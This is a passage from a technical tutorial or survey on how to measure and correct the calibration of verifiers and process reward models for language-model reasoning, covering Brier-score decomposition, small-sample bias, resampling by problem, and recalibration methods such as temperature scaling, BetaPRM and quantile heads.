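The second verifier has 91% of the highest possible pooled resolution and an excellent pooled AUROC, but it is useless for deciding which solutions to abandon after the first step, where stopping would save the most computation. The later steps dominate the pooled figures because they have more variance to explain. Calculating the three terms separately for each step reveals the problem.

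When the data cover many problems, differences in difficulty add a constant amount to the variance of p at every step. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, that amount is 0.16, and the steps can add only another 0.09 by the end. Verifier A, which gives every solution the pass rate of its problem, would have a resolution of 0.16 at every step, which is close to the best possible early on. If a verifier's resolution stays flat while the variance of p rises, its scores probably depend only on the problem, not the solution.

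Pooling can also conceal miscalibration that changes with the step. Because of the martingale property, a calibrated verifier's mean score over the same set of attempts should be the same at every step. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) sampled one attempt by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra at each of 500 software-repair tasks, and a language model judge used a rubric to score the attempts at every tenth step. The mean score instead rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. The final outcomes were the same, so the mean score at one or both of those steps must have been at least 0.21 from the true success rate. The log loss rose from 0.755 to 3.514, while a constant score of 0.5 would have given 0.693. The paper concludes that the judge's scores are suitable for comparing attempts at the same step, but not for comparing different steps of one attempt.

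This check requires the same attempts at each step. If incorrect solutions tend to be longer, the solutions still unfinished at step 20 have a lower success rate than the whole set, and a calibrated verifier's mean score should fall. Pooling the steps also gives long solutions more weight. If half the solutions are correct, and correct ones have four steps while incorrect ones have eight, a third of the prefixes come from correct solutions.

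Evidence is mixed on how early real signals become informative. *STEP* (2026) combined a model's commitment to its final answer at each step into one score and varied the weight of early and late steps. With Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose on every dataset as later steps received more weight. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes and found a signal within the first few reasoning tokens. With problem difficulty controlled, that signal stayed stable as the prefix grew.

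These findings are compatible, because the variance of p sets an upper limit on a verifier's resolution, which the verifier may not reach. But the first few words of a solution rarely determine whether it succeeds, so a strong signal there may come from differences between problems that the control for difficulty did not remove.

### BetaPRM: predicting a distribution for the success probability

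A process reward model normally produces one number per step. Li and colleagues built BetaPRM, which produces a Beta distribution over possible values of p. The distribution has two parameters. The mean μ serves as the usual score, and the concentration κ determines how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

When μ = 0.5, σ is 0.22 for κ = 4 and 0.05 for κ = 99. The model calculates μ from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as many other verifiers do, and a small additional layer produces κ.

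For training, BetaPRM uses the probability that its distribution assigns to the observed count. First p comes from the Beta distribution, then K comes from N rollouts with that success probability. Averaging over p gives the Beta-Binomial distribution:

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

Here α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ, C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts out of N, and B is the Beta function. The main part of the loss is −ln P(K). With N = 16 and μ = 0.5, it works as follows:

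| Successes out of 16 | Loss, extremely high κ | Loss, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 4.0 |

A high concentration κ reduces the first term of the loss if the mean μ is right and increases it a lot if μ is wrong. A second term multiplies κ by the absolute difference between μ and K/N, which further discourages confident mistakes. Because of rollout noise, this difference averages about 0.1 at p = 0.5 even if μ is exactly right, so the second term also lowers κ for some accurate predictions. Removing this term reduced average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.0 percentage points in the one model tested.

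Standard training already fits the counts, because multiplying the usual cross-entropy by N gives the negative log-likelihood of K under a binomial distribution, apart from a constant. Its expected loss is lowest at s = p. Li and colleagues' argument that standard training treats the noisy ratio K/N as the true success probability is therefore somewhat unfair. Their real addition is κ, which can represent large differences in success probability among prefixes that look alike to the model.

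The paper calls this concentration "reliability", but Murphy's reliability term measures something different. The concentration is the model's own confidence in a single prediction, with higher values meaning more confidence. Murphy's term compares many predictions with outcomes, and lower is better. For example, a model could give a prefix a mean of 0.9 with a very high concentration when the prefix's success probability is 0.5. The prediction would look very reliable by the paper's definition but would add to the error that Murphy's term measures.

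### Better selection, worse calibration

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard process reward model on the same data, starting from each of four models that process images and text. Both kinds of verifier then chose among the same 16 candidate solutions for each problem on four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics problems with images. The table gives the average improvement over a single sample, in percentage points.

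| Starting model | Standard | BetaPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 7.75 | 9.04 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.00 | 8.46 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.58 | 7.95 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.45 | 9.11 | 2.66 |

The gains are consistent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better mean step scores from the effect of an added penalty. The standard model ranked solutions by their mean step score. BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with a high σ, using a penalty weight and a threshold selected from a grid of 15 combinations. On a separate test of finding incorrect steps, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

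None of these results measure calibration, and the paper reports neither a Brier score nor an ECE. Its error-detection test used the best threshold for each model, so a uniform shift in the scores would not have changed the test's results.

Qiao and colleagues measured calibration when they used BetaPRM as a baseline for their own method. They retrained BetaPRM from the official code on InternVL3-8B, with three random seeds, and tested it on 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks.

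| Average over four benchmarks | Standard | BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against K/16 | 0.2090 | 0.2251 |
| ECE | 0.2567 | 0.2858 |
| Best-of-16 accuracy | 54.96% | 55.65% |

BetaPRM had a worse Brier score and ECE on all four benchmarks, although the differences in Brier score on two benchmarks and in ECE on one were small compared with the variation between seeds. It was still better at selection by 0.7 points on average, about half the gain the original paper reports for this starting model on a partly different set of benchmarks.

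The ECE also gives a minimum for the reliability term, because a mean of squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the mean gap. On the MathVision benchmark, BetaPRM's ECE of 0.378 implies a binned reliability error of at least 0.143, and its Brier score is 0.238. For the standard model, the minimum is 0.103 and the Brier score is 0.203. Most of each Brier score is therefore miscalibration, with rollout noise accounting for no more than 0.016.

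Part of that error comes from a change of generator, since earlier InternVL2.5 models produced the training rollouts and InternVL3-8B produced the test rollouts. That change affects both verifiers, so it does not by itself explain why BetaPRM did worse. One possible reason is its training loss. Cross-entropy favors the correct mean however success probabilities are distributed among similar prefixes, but the Beta-Binomial loss is only certain to do so if they follow a Beta distribution.

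## How far can the terms be trusted with few samples per problem?

With few solutions, chance makes a verifier look both worse calibrated and more discriminating than it is. Observed frequencies differ from the true ones, and the formulas for reliability and resolution square these differences, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. Using several solutions to the same problem makes this worse, because they contain less information than the same number of solutions to different problems.

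### Noise in the bins

Let qₖ be the success frequency that bin k would have with unlimited data, and q̂ₖ the frequency among its nₖ actual solutions. If the outcomes are independent, q̂ₖ has variance qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. For a bin with mean score s, this variance adds to the squared gap:

average of (s − q̂ₖ)² = (s − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ

Reliability weights the bin by its share of all n solutions, nₖ/n, and nₖ cancels. On average, the reliability estimate is therefore too high by

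(1/n) Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

A bin with three solutions adds as much bias as a bin with 300 and the same frequency.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated verifier scores 200 solutions, which fall evenly into ten bins with q(1 − q) near 0.2. Its reliability should be zero, but the estimate averages 10 × 0.2/200 = 0.01, and about one test set in 20 gives more than 0.018. With 20 solutions per bin, the observed frequency is typically off by 0.08, so the verifier's ECE is also about 0.08 instead of zero.

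Resolution is too high by nearly as much. Its bias is the same sum minus b(1 − b)/n, because the observed base rate shifts with the observed rates in the bins. In this example, a verifier that outputs random numbers would have an estimated resolution of about 0.009. Uncertainty is too low by b(1 − b)/n, or 0.001. The three biases cancel in the Brier score, so the total is more trustworthy than the individual terms.

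Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, point out that the resolution estimate can also be too low on average when there are few bins and their frequencies are extreme. For two equal bins with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of q(1 − q) is 0.18, which is less than b(1 − b) = 0.25.

For the log loss, each bin adds a bias of about 1/(2n) nats to the reliability term, where n is the total number of solutions. This bias is almost the same whatever fraction of the bin's solutions are correct. With ten bins and 200 solutions, the total bias is about 0.025 nats.

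*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three confidence signals on 842 questions and found reliability errors of 0.0017, 0.0022 and 0.0081. With ten bins, chance alone would add about 0.002 to each error, so the first two values may be entirely noise. The differences in resolution, from 0.032 to 0.064, are much too large to come from this noise.

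### The optimistic estimate of what recalibration can achieve

Uncertainty minus resolution is supposed to be the Brier score a verifier would have after perfect recalibration. Bröcker showed in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the usual estimate of this score is too low.

In the example with ten bins, the best possible Brier score is 0.20, but the estimate of it averages 0.19. If a developer replaced the verifier's scores, which are already perfect, with the observed frequencies, the average Brier score on new solutions would rise from 0.20 to 0.21 because the noise in those frequencies adds error.

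### Subtracting the bias

The bias depends on qₖ(1 − qₖ), which one can estimate from the same bin. Ferro and Fricker's correction first calculates the expected noise:

noise = (1/n) Σ nₖq̂ₖ(1 − q̂ₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

With b̂ for the observed base rate, the corrected terms are

corrected reliability = reliability − noise

corrected resolution = resolution − noise + b̂(1 − b̂)/(n − 1)

corrected uncertainty = b̂(1 − b̂) + b̂(1 − b̂)/(n − 1)

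The additions and subtractions cancel, so the terms still add up to the same total. For the verifier that gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the correction barely matters with 1,000 solutions. With 100 solutions and the same observed frequencies, it removes a quarter of the reliability error:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0220 | 0.0624 | 0.2484 |
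| Corrected, 1,000 solutions | 0.0214 | 0.0621 | 0.2486 |
| Corrected, 100 solutions | 0.0163 | 0.0592 | 0.2509 |

The correction assumes that outcomes are independent, that the evaluator chose the bins without looking at the outcomes, and that each bin has at least two solutions, because a single outcome gives no information about the variance in its bin. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased, but theirs is less biased than the standard one.

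Removing the bias does not remove the random error. If the bin sizes are fixed, the variance of the reliability estimate is approximately

(4/n) Σ wₖ(sₖ − qₖ)²qₖ(1 − qₖ)

For the 100 solutions, this gives a standard error of 0.013, so a corrected reliability of 0.016 is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 solutions, the standard error is 0.004. The approximation fails for a perfectly calibrated verifier, where it gives a standard error of zero although the estimate still varies.

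Correction also makes the estimates somewhat more variable, because the amount of noise subtracted is also an estimate. Corrected reliability is often negative when the true value is near zero. A negative value means only that the data show no miscalibration.

### Fewer bins, or bins chosen by the data

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. In the Pacific temperature forecasts of Stephenson and colleagues, reliability and resolution were both zero with one bin and higher with ten. Chance explains little of that increase, since ten bins add only about 0.0005 to reliability when there are 4,928 independent forecasts. (Forecasts for neighboring places on the same date are not independent, so the real noise was larger.)

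The position of the bins matters as well as their number. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots observed frequency against forecast probability for 92 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins differ drastically.

Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which merges neighboring scores until the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. The algorithm starts with each solution in its own group. For example, with eight solutions:

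| Score | Outcome | Fitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The correct solution at 0.20 scores lower than the incorrect ones at 0.35 and 0.50, so the algorithm merges all three. It does the same with the solutions at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The verifier's Brier score is 0.240, the fitted frequencies score 0.167 and the base rate scores 0.250. Reliability is therefore 0.074 and resolution 0.083. Neither term can be negative, and the method doesn't require anyone to choose bins.

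CORP does not eliminate the noise. Random scores for eight solutions, half of them correct, would have an average resolution of roughly 0.05. In general, if scores are random and outcomes independent, the average resolution under CORP is b(1 − b)/n times (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This grows much more slowly than the number of distinct scores. For 200 solutions with b(1 − b) = 0.2, the methods compare as follows:

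| Method | Average resolution of random scores |
|---|---|
| 5 bins | 0.004 |
| CORP | 0.005 |
| 10 bins | 0.009 |
| 20 bins | 0.019 |
| Every score in its own bin | 0.199 |

In the last row, resolution equals estimated uncertainty, so the random scores look like a perfect verifier.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan also compared the methods in simulations with 128 to 8,192 forecasts. CORP generally estimated the true frequencies more accurately than any of the binning methods. But a very small number of bins did slightly better when the true frequency hardly changed with the score, as is the case for verifiers with low resolution. Siegert suggests logistic regression as another way to avoid overfitting. It fits a smooth curve with few parameters, but the curve can be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape.

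One can check whether a reliability error could be due to chance by simulating outcomes from the forecast probabilities and seeing how large the error usually gets. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of simulation for solar flare forecasts and drew bands that contain 90% of the simulated curves. The curves for two forecasts with reliability errors of 0.006 and 0.007 stayed mostly inside the bands, while those for two others, with errors of 0.014 and 0.034, went far outside. The simulation assumes that cases are independent, but repeated solutions to the same problem are not.

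### Repeated solutions to one problem

If one solution to a problem is correct, another is more likely to be correct, because the problem is probably easy for the generator. The correlation ρ between two outcomes on the same problem is the variance of the pass rates divided by b(1 − b). When half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Survey statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model benchmarks. With m solutions per problem, the variance of the overall success rate is larger than for independent solutions by a factor of

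1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 problems and 16 solutions each, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.64 = 10.6, so the 1,600 solutions determine the base rate only as well as 1,600/10.6 = 151 independent ones. The standard error is 0.041, whereas treating all the solutions as independent would give 0.0125. Unlimited solutions to these 100 problems would raise the equivalent number only to 156.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that pass rates on many benchmarks roughly follow a Beta(b, 1 − b) distribution. This distribution has variance b(1 − b)/2, so ρ is about 0.5. More accurate models tend to have a larger share of problems that they almost always or almost never solve, which raises ρ.

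Related questions cause the same trouble. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without allowing for groups of related questions. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. Variants of a problem in an evaluation set should therefore be treated as one group.

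The design effect differs for each term. Verifier A gives every solution its problem's pass rate, so outcomes within its bins are uncorrelated. Each solution with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct, regardless of whether the others are correct. Verifier B's flagged solutions are correct far more often on easy problems than on hard ones, so their outcomes remain correlated. If the 100 problems are a random sample, the noise in B's reliability is about four times what the formula for independent solutions gives. Ferro and Fricker's correction would subtract 0.0002, but the real bias is 0.0008.

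### Resampling whole problems

A bootstrap can account for all this without a separate formula for each term. The evaluator draws 100 problems at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the evaluation set, keeping all the solutions and scores for each problem drawn. The evaluator then recalculates every term, repeats the procedure many times, and uses the spread of the results to measure how uncertain each term is.

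*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses 2,000 such resamples and evaluates all methods on the same ones. This makes comparisons more precise, because a resample with many hard problems affects every method. The software library in *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups, such as repeated answers to one question.

The bootstrap adds the same noise a second time, so it doesn't remove bias. If a perfectly calibrated verifier has an estimated reliability of 0.010, the resamples average about 0.020, and an interval based on their percentiles cannot include the true value of zero. But the difference between the two numbers estimates the bias, and subtracting it from 0.010 gives about zero. Resampling by problem makes this correction also account for the correlation between solutions.

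With few problems, the intervals are unreliable. *GYROval* mentions a conventional minimum of about 50 groups, below which the usual formulas for grouped data underestimate the variance. *Position* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations, these intervals failed even when the standard errors accounted for grouping. It recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

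Even a valid interval may be too wide to show whether there is an effect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* found no detectable gain from adding internal signals to a difficulty baseline, but the test used only 17 held-out problems and two models. The estimated gain in AUROC was 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167, which is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

### Pass rates from four solutions

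Terms calculated within each problem have a more serious bias, because each problem has only a few solutions. If r is the pass rate and r̂ the share of correct solutions among m, then

average of r̂(1 − r̂) = r(1 − r)(1 − 1/m)

With four solutions, the estimated within-problem uncertainty is a quarter too low. The missing variance appears as differences between problems. If every problem has a pass rate of 0.5, the observed rates from four solutions still have a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, as though some problems were harder than others. (Rollout labels for unfinished solutions have the same kind of noise.)

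Wang's correction subtracts the average of r̂(1 − r̂)/(m − 1) from the variance of the observed pass rates. In this example, r̂(1 − r̂) averages 0.1875, so the correction subtracts 0.1875/3 = 0.0625 and leaves a variance of zero. Wang tested a version of the correction for differences between two models on MATH500, treating estimates from 1,000 answers per question as the truth. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimated between-question variance had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not help because every question contributes the same bias.

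### Within-problem resolution from few solutions

Within-problem resolution needs an observed frequency for each score on each problem. If all four solutions to a problem have different scores, every frequency is 0 or 1 and any verifier looks perfect. Coarse scores reduce the problem but don't solve it. The table gives the average estimate for verifier B and for a verifier that flags half of all solutions at random, on problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1:

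| Solutions per problem | Verifier B | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Unlimited | 0.015 | 0 |

With four solutions per problem, the estimated resolution of the random flags is higher than B's true resolution. Averaging over a million problems would not change these numbers. Ferro and Fricker's correction does not help here because many groups contain only one solution.

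Using pairs of solutions to the same problem avoids this difficulty. Half the share of pairs with different outcomes is an unbiased estimate of within-problem uncertainty whenever there are m ≥ 2 samples per problem. Pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution also give the within-problem AUROC without bins or estimated frequencies.

### Which problems the within-problem AUROC describes

Within-problem AUROC leaves out problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect, and small samples produce many of these. With four solutions per problem, the probability that all four have the same outcome is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 66% at a pass rate of 0.9, but only 12.5% at a pass rate of 0.5. The measure therefore mostly reflects problems of medium difficulty.

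A few problems can supply most of the same-problem pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* used 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each, and 22 of the problems supplied 84% of the pairs. A probe of the model's activity after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC on those 22 problems was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem result describes only 22 problems, although they have 5,632 solutions in total.

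Evaluators still differ in how they combine results across problems. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) averages the per-problem AUROCs with equal weight, while *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* pools the same-problem pairs, which makes a problem's average weight proportional to r(1 − r).

With equal averaging, the result depends on the number of solutions. Suppose a verifier has an AUROC of 0.9 on problems with a pass rate of 0.5, and 0.6 on an equal number of problems with a pass rate of 0.9. With more solutions per problem, more of the easy problems have mixed outcomes and enter the average:

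| Solutions per problem | Equal average | Pooled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.765 | 0.821 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 | 0.821 |

Pooling pairs makes results with different numbers of solutions comparable, but it gives little weight to problems that the generator almost always or almost never solves. In the 22-problem study, separate probes for each problem found a clear signal on three problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. Failures were rare on these three, which had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they would get almost no weight in a weighted average.

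*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows how much precision is lost within problems. It studied measures of a model's certainty about its next words in 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. In all 60, the measure separated correct from incorrect solutions better across questions than within them. But on average only about 1% of the pairs of solutions came from the same question, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in only 47 of the 60 combinations.

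Estimating a problem's difficulty from few solutions can also mislead evaluators. To avoid using a solution's own outcome, they often take the pass rate of the problem's other solutions. If three of four solutions are correct, each correct one gets 2/3 and the incorrect one gets 3/3. This estimate always ranks a problem's incorrect solutions above its correct ones, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* therefore uses 0.5 rather than zero as the benchmark for a verifier with no within-problem information.

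### More problems or more solutions per problem?

Suppose an evaluator can generate and check at most 1,600 solutions, and half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

| Problems × solutions | Equivalent independent solutions | Problems with mixed outcomes | Correct–incorrect pairs within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 × 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 × 4 | 548 | 138 | 432 |
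| 100 × 16 | 151 | 81 | 2,160 |
| 25 × 64 | 39 | 25 | 9,072 |

The first design is best for the base rate and pooled calibration but cannot measure ranking within a problem. The last design has the most pairs, but they come from only 25 problems, which may not represent other problems. Four to 16 solutions per problem is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator needs to measure both pooled calibration and ranking within a problem.

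Miller's calculations for average accuracy support the same conclusion. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. Six answers per question reduce the variance by 5/9, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than 2/3.

Extra answers per question help more when two generators are compared on the same problems, because much of the difficulty is common to both and cancels in the difference. Wang found that on MATH500, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a difference as the randomness of the answers did. Wang measured differences in accuracy, so the balance may be different for verifier scores.

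### A procedure for evaluating a verifier

The following steps need only a table with one row per solution, giving the problem, the score and the outcome.

1. Collect at least 100 problems if possible, with four to 16 solutions each. Use the same number for every problem, and treat variants of a problem as one group.
2. Calculate the pooled terms with CORP, or with five to ten bins chosen before looking at the outcomes. Report the method and the number of bins.
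3. Calculate (1/n) Σ q̂ₖ(1 − q̂ₖ) for the bins. If reliability is not clearly larger than this, the data provide no good evidence of miscalibration. The true noise may be several times larger when solutions share problems.
4. Resample whole problems 2,000 times and repeat the entire calculation each time, including the CORP fit. Subtract the estimated bias and report the standard errors. To compare two verifiers, use the same resamples for both and look at the difference.
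5. Estimate within-problem uncertainty and AUROC from pairs of solutions to the same problem, with ties counting half. Report how many problems had mixed outcomes and what share of the pairs came from the ten largest contributors.
6. Shuffle the scores among the solutions to each problem and recalculate the within-problem measures, several hundred times. If the real result is no better than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the verifier can choose between solutions to the same problem.

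## What can recalibration repair?

Recalibration changes a verifier's scores after training so that they match observed frequencies. The standard methods replace each score s with g(s), where g is a function fitted to solutions with known outcomes. This can lower the reliability error but cannot raise resolution, because solutions with the same old score always get the same new one. Recent work on process reward models often instead uses a new prediction head, which reads the verifier's internal activations and can raise or lower resolution.

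### Why rescaling leaves resolution as it was

Suppose g gives each distinct score a distinct new value. The groups of solutions then stay the same, and each keeps its weight wₖ and observed frequency qₖ. Resolution, Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)², depends only on these weights and frequencies, so it doesn't change. The scores pₖ appear only in reliability, so any change in the Brier score is a change in reliability. If g is also strictly increasing, the scores keep their order and AUROC stays the same.

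A function that gives groups i and j the same new score merges them, which lowers resolution by

wᵢwⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) × (qᵢ − qⱼ)²

The loss is zero only if the two groups have the same observed frequency.

No relabelling of the verifier's scores can bring the Brier score below uncertainty minus resolution, as in *Calibeating* (2022). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the corresponding result for every proper scoring rule, including the log loss.

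### What the standard methods do to each term

Temperature scaling divides the input z of the sigmoid function by a fitted number T, so the new score is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). Values of T above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 push them away from it. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the input, which can shift all the scores up or down. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression does the same with groups that it forms by merging neighboring scores.

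The table shows the effect of some of these corrections on the verifier that scores each of 1,000 solutions 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. Temperature and Platt scaling use their best-fitting parameters.

| Correction | New scores | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.0220 | 0.0624 | 0.2080 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.55 | 0.80, 0.57, 0.29 | 0.0165 | 0.0624 | 0.2025 |
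| Platt scaling | 0.74, 0.43, 0.16 | 0.0034 | 0.0624 | 0.1894 |
| Binning, top two groups merged | 0.61, 0.61, 0.10 | 0 | 0.0555 | 0.1929 |
| Observed frequency of each group | 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 | 0.0624 | 0.1860 |

Temperature scaling repairs only a quarter of the reliability error. This verifier overestimates at both ends of the scale, so scores of 0.9 should move towards 0.5 and scores of 0.2 should move away from 0.5, but no single temperature T does both. It also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a verifier gives 0.8 to solutions that almost never succeed, temperature scaling can only lower the score to just above 0.5.

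Binning removes all of the reliability error here, but its Brier score is still worse than Platt scaling's because binning loses resolution. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose binning.

This happens with real classifiers too. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. Binning methods ranked well on ECE but did worse than smooth functions on the Brier score, and on several benchmarks they did worse than no recalibration. For yes-or-no predictions, the best methods on average were Platt scaling and two closely related methods. The benchmark covers tabular data and images but not language models, so the ranking may differ for verifiers.

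Berta and colleagues judge a recalibration method by how much it lowers the Brier score. Applying a function to the original scores cannot raise resolution, so any reduction must come from better reliability, and any loss of resolution makes the reduction smaller.

These rules apply to true resolution, and estimates can behave differently. With equal-width bins, rescaling moves some scores into other bins, so the estimated resolution can rise or fall even though the true resolution hasn't changed. CORP uses only the order of the scores, so its estimate stays the same after any strictly increasing rescaling.

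Rescaling can also change which solution a process reward model selects if the developer averages the step scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.90 and 0.50, and another has 0.72 for both steps. The second has the higher average, 0.72 against 0.70. After temperature scaling with T = 2, the first has the higher average, 0.625 against 0.616. Using each solution's lowest step score instead avoids this, because temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order.

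### What a new prediction head can change

A verifier computes its score from a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. The score may leave out much of what the hidden state contains. For a prefix with success probability p, write c for the average success probability of all prefixes with the same score s. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected Brier score as follows:

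Brier score = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score is the sum of three terms. The first is reliability. The second is the information lost between the input and the score, which equals the variance of the success probability p minus resolution. The third is chance in the remaining steps. In the paper's example, p is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the verifier always gives a score of 0.5. Reliability is then zero, the information loss is 0.16 and chance accounts for 0.09.

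Applying a function to the score can reduce only the first term. A new head can also reduce the second, if it uses information in the hidden state that the old head did not use. But it may instead lose information that the old head used, especially if there is little training data or the training data differ from the test data.

Whether such a gain counts as reliability or resolution depends on which data the evaluator pools. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to prefixes from an easy benchmark, 70% of which succeed, and to equally many from a hard one, where 5% succeed. Any function of the score must give all these prefixes the same value, and the best choice is their overall success rate, 0.375. A new head that can distinguish the hard problems can give 0.70 and 0.05 instead. If each benchmark is evaluated separately, this change removes a reliability error of 0.325² = 0.106. If the two are pooled,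 0.375 is already calibrated, so the same 0.106 appears as a gain in resolution.

### A quantile head for process reward models

Park and colleagues corrected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, for six generators. For each one, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set and labelled every prefix with the success rate of eight rollouts. They replaced the verifier's head and fine-tuned a small number of added weights in every fourth layer, which also changed the hidden state.

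The new head predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The loss is therefore lowest when the real success rate exceeds the estimate in 90% of similar cases. At the start of training, all three outputs equal the verifier's original score.

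The table gives Brier scores against the rollout success rates, before and after the correction. The corrected score is the median. The test problems are MATH500 and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2414 | 0.0692 | 0.1936 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 |
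| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2045 | 0.1210 | 0.2274 | 0.0414 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.1541 | 0.1271 | 0.3302 | 0.0727 | 0.0932 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.1008 | 0.0818 | 0.2894 | 0.0721 | 0.0885 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.1614 | 0.0888 | 0.3846 | 0.0782 | 0.0784 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.1480 | 0.0828 | 0.4144 | 0.0694 | 0.1411 |

Recalibration improved the scores in all 12 cases, and most of the original error came from overestimation. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, prefixes with scores above their success rate contributed 0.1918 of the original error of 0.1936.

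The right target for calibration is the mean success rate of similar-looking prefixes rather than the median, because only the mean gets the best Brier score. If 60% of these prefixes never succeed and 40% succeed half the time, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0, so a verifier that outputs the median has a reliability error of 0.04.

### What the AIME result shows

Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems in only 0.42% of attempts, so a verifier could achieve most of the fall from 0.1936 to 0.0029, the most impressive-looking result in the table, by always answering zero. Such a verifier has a Brier score equal to the average of (K/8)², where K is the number of successful rollouts. That can't exceed the average of K/8, which is about 0.0042 if prefixes succeed as often as whole solutions. Always answering zero would therefore have achieved at least 0.1894 of the 0.1907 improvement.

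Uncertainty is also at most 0.0042, and resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, so a change in resolution can explain no more than about 2% of the gain. The rest comes from better reliability. The corrected verifier's ECE is 0.0041, almost the same as if it always answered zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, always answering zero would score about 0.027 or better, which beats the corrected verifier's 0.0414.

The same argument does not settle the question on MATH500. Llama-3.2-1B has a pass rate of 0.2255 there, so resolution could be as high as 0.17. The reliability error lies between the square of the ECE and the whole Brier score, a range of 0.078 to 0.241 before the correction and 0.009 to 0.069 after it. Reliability certainly improved, but resolution may have risen too.

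Neither Park and colleagues nor the two later studies of process reward models discussed below report the three terms. An evaluator with the scores and outcomes could compute the terms by applying CORP to the old and new scores on the same test prefixes.

### Comparison with the standard methods

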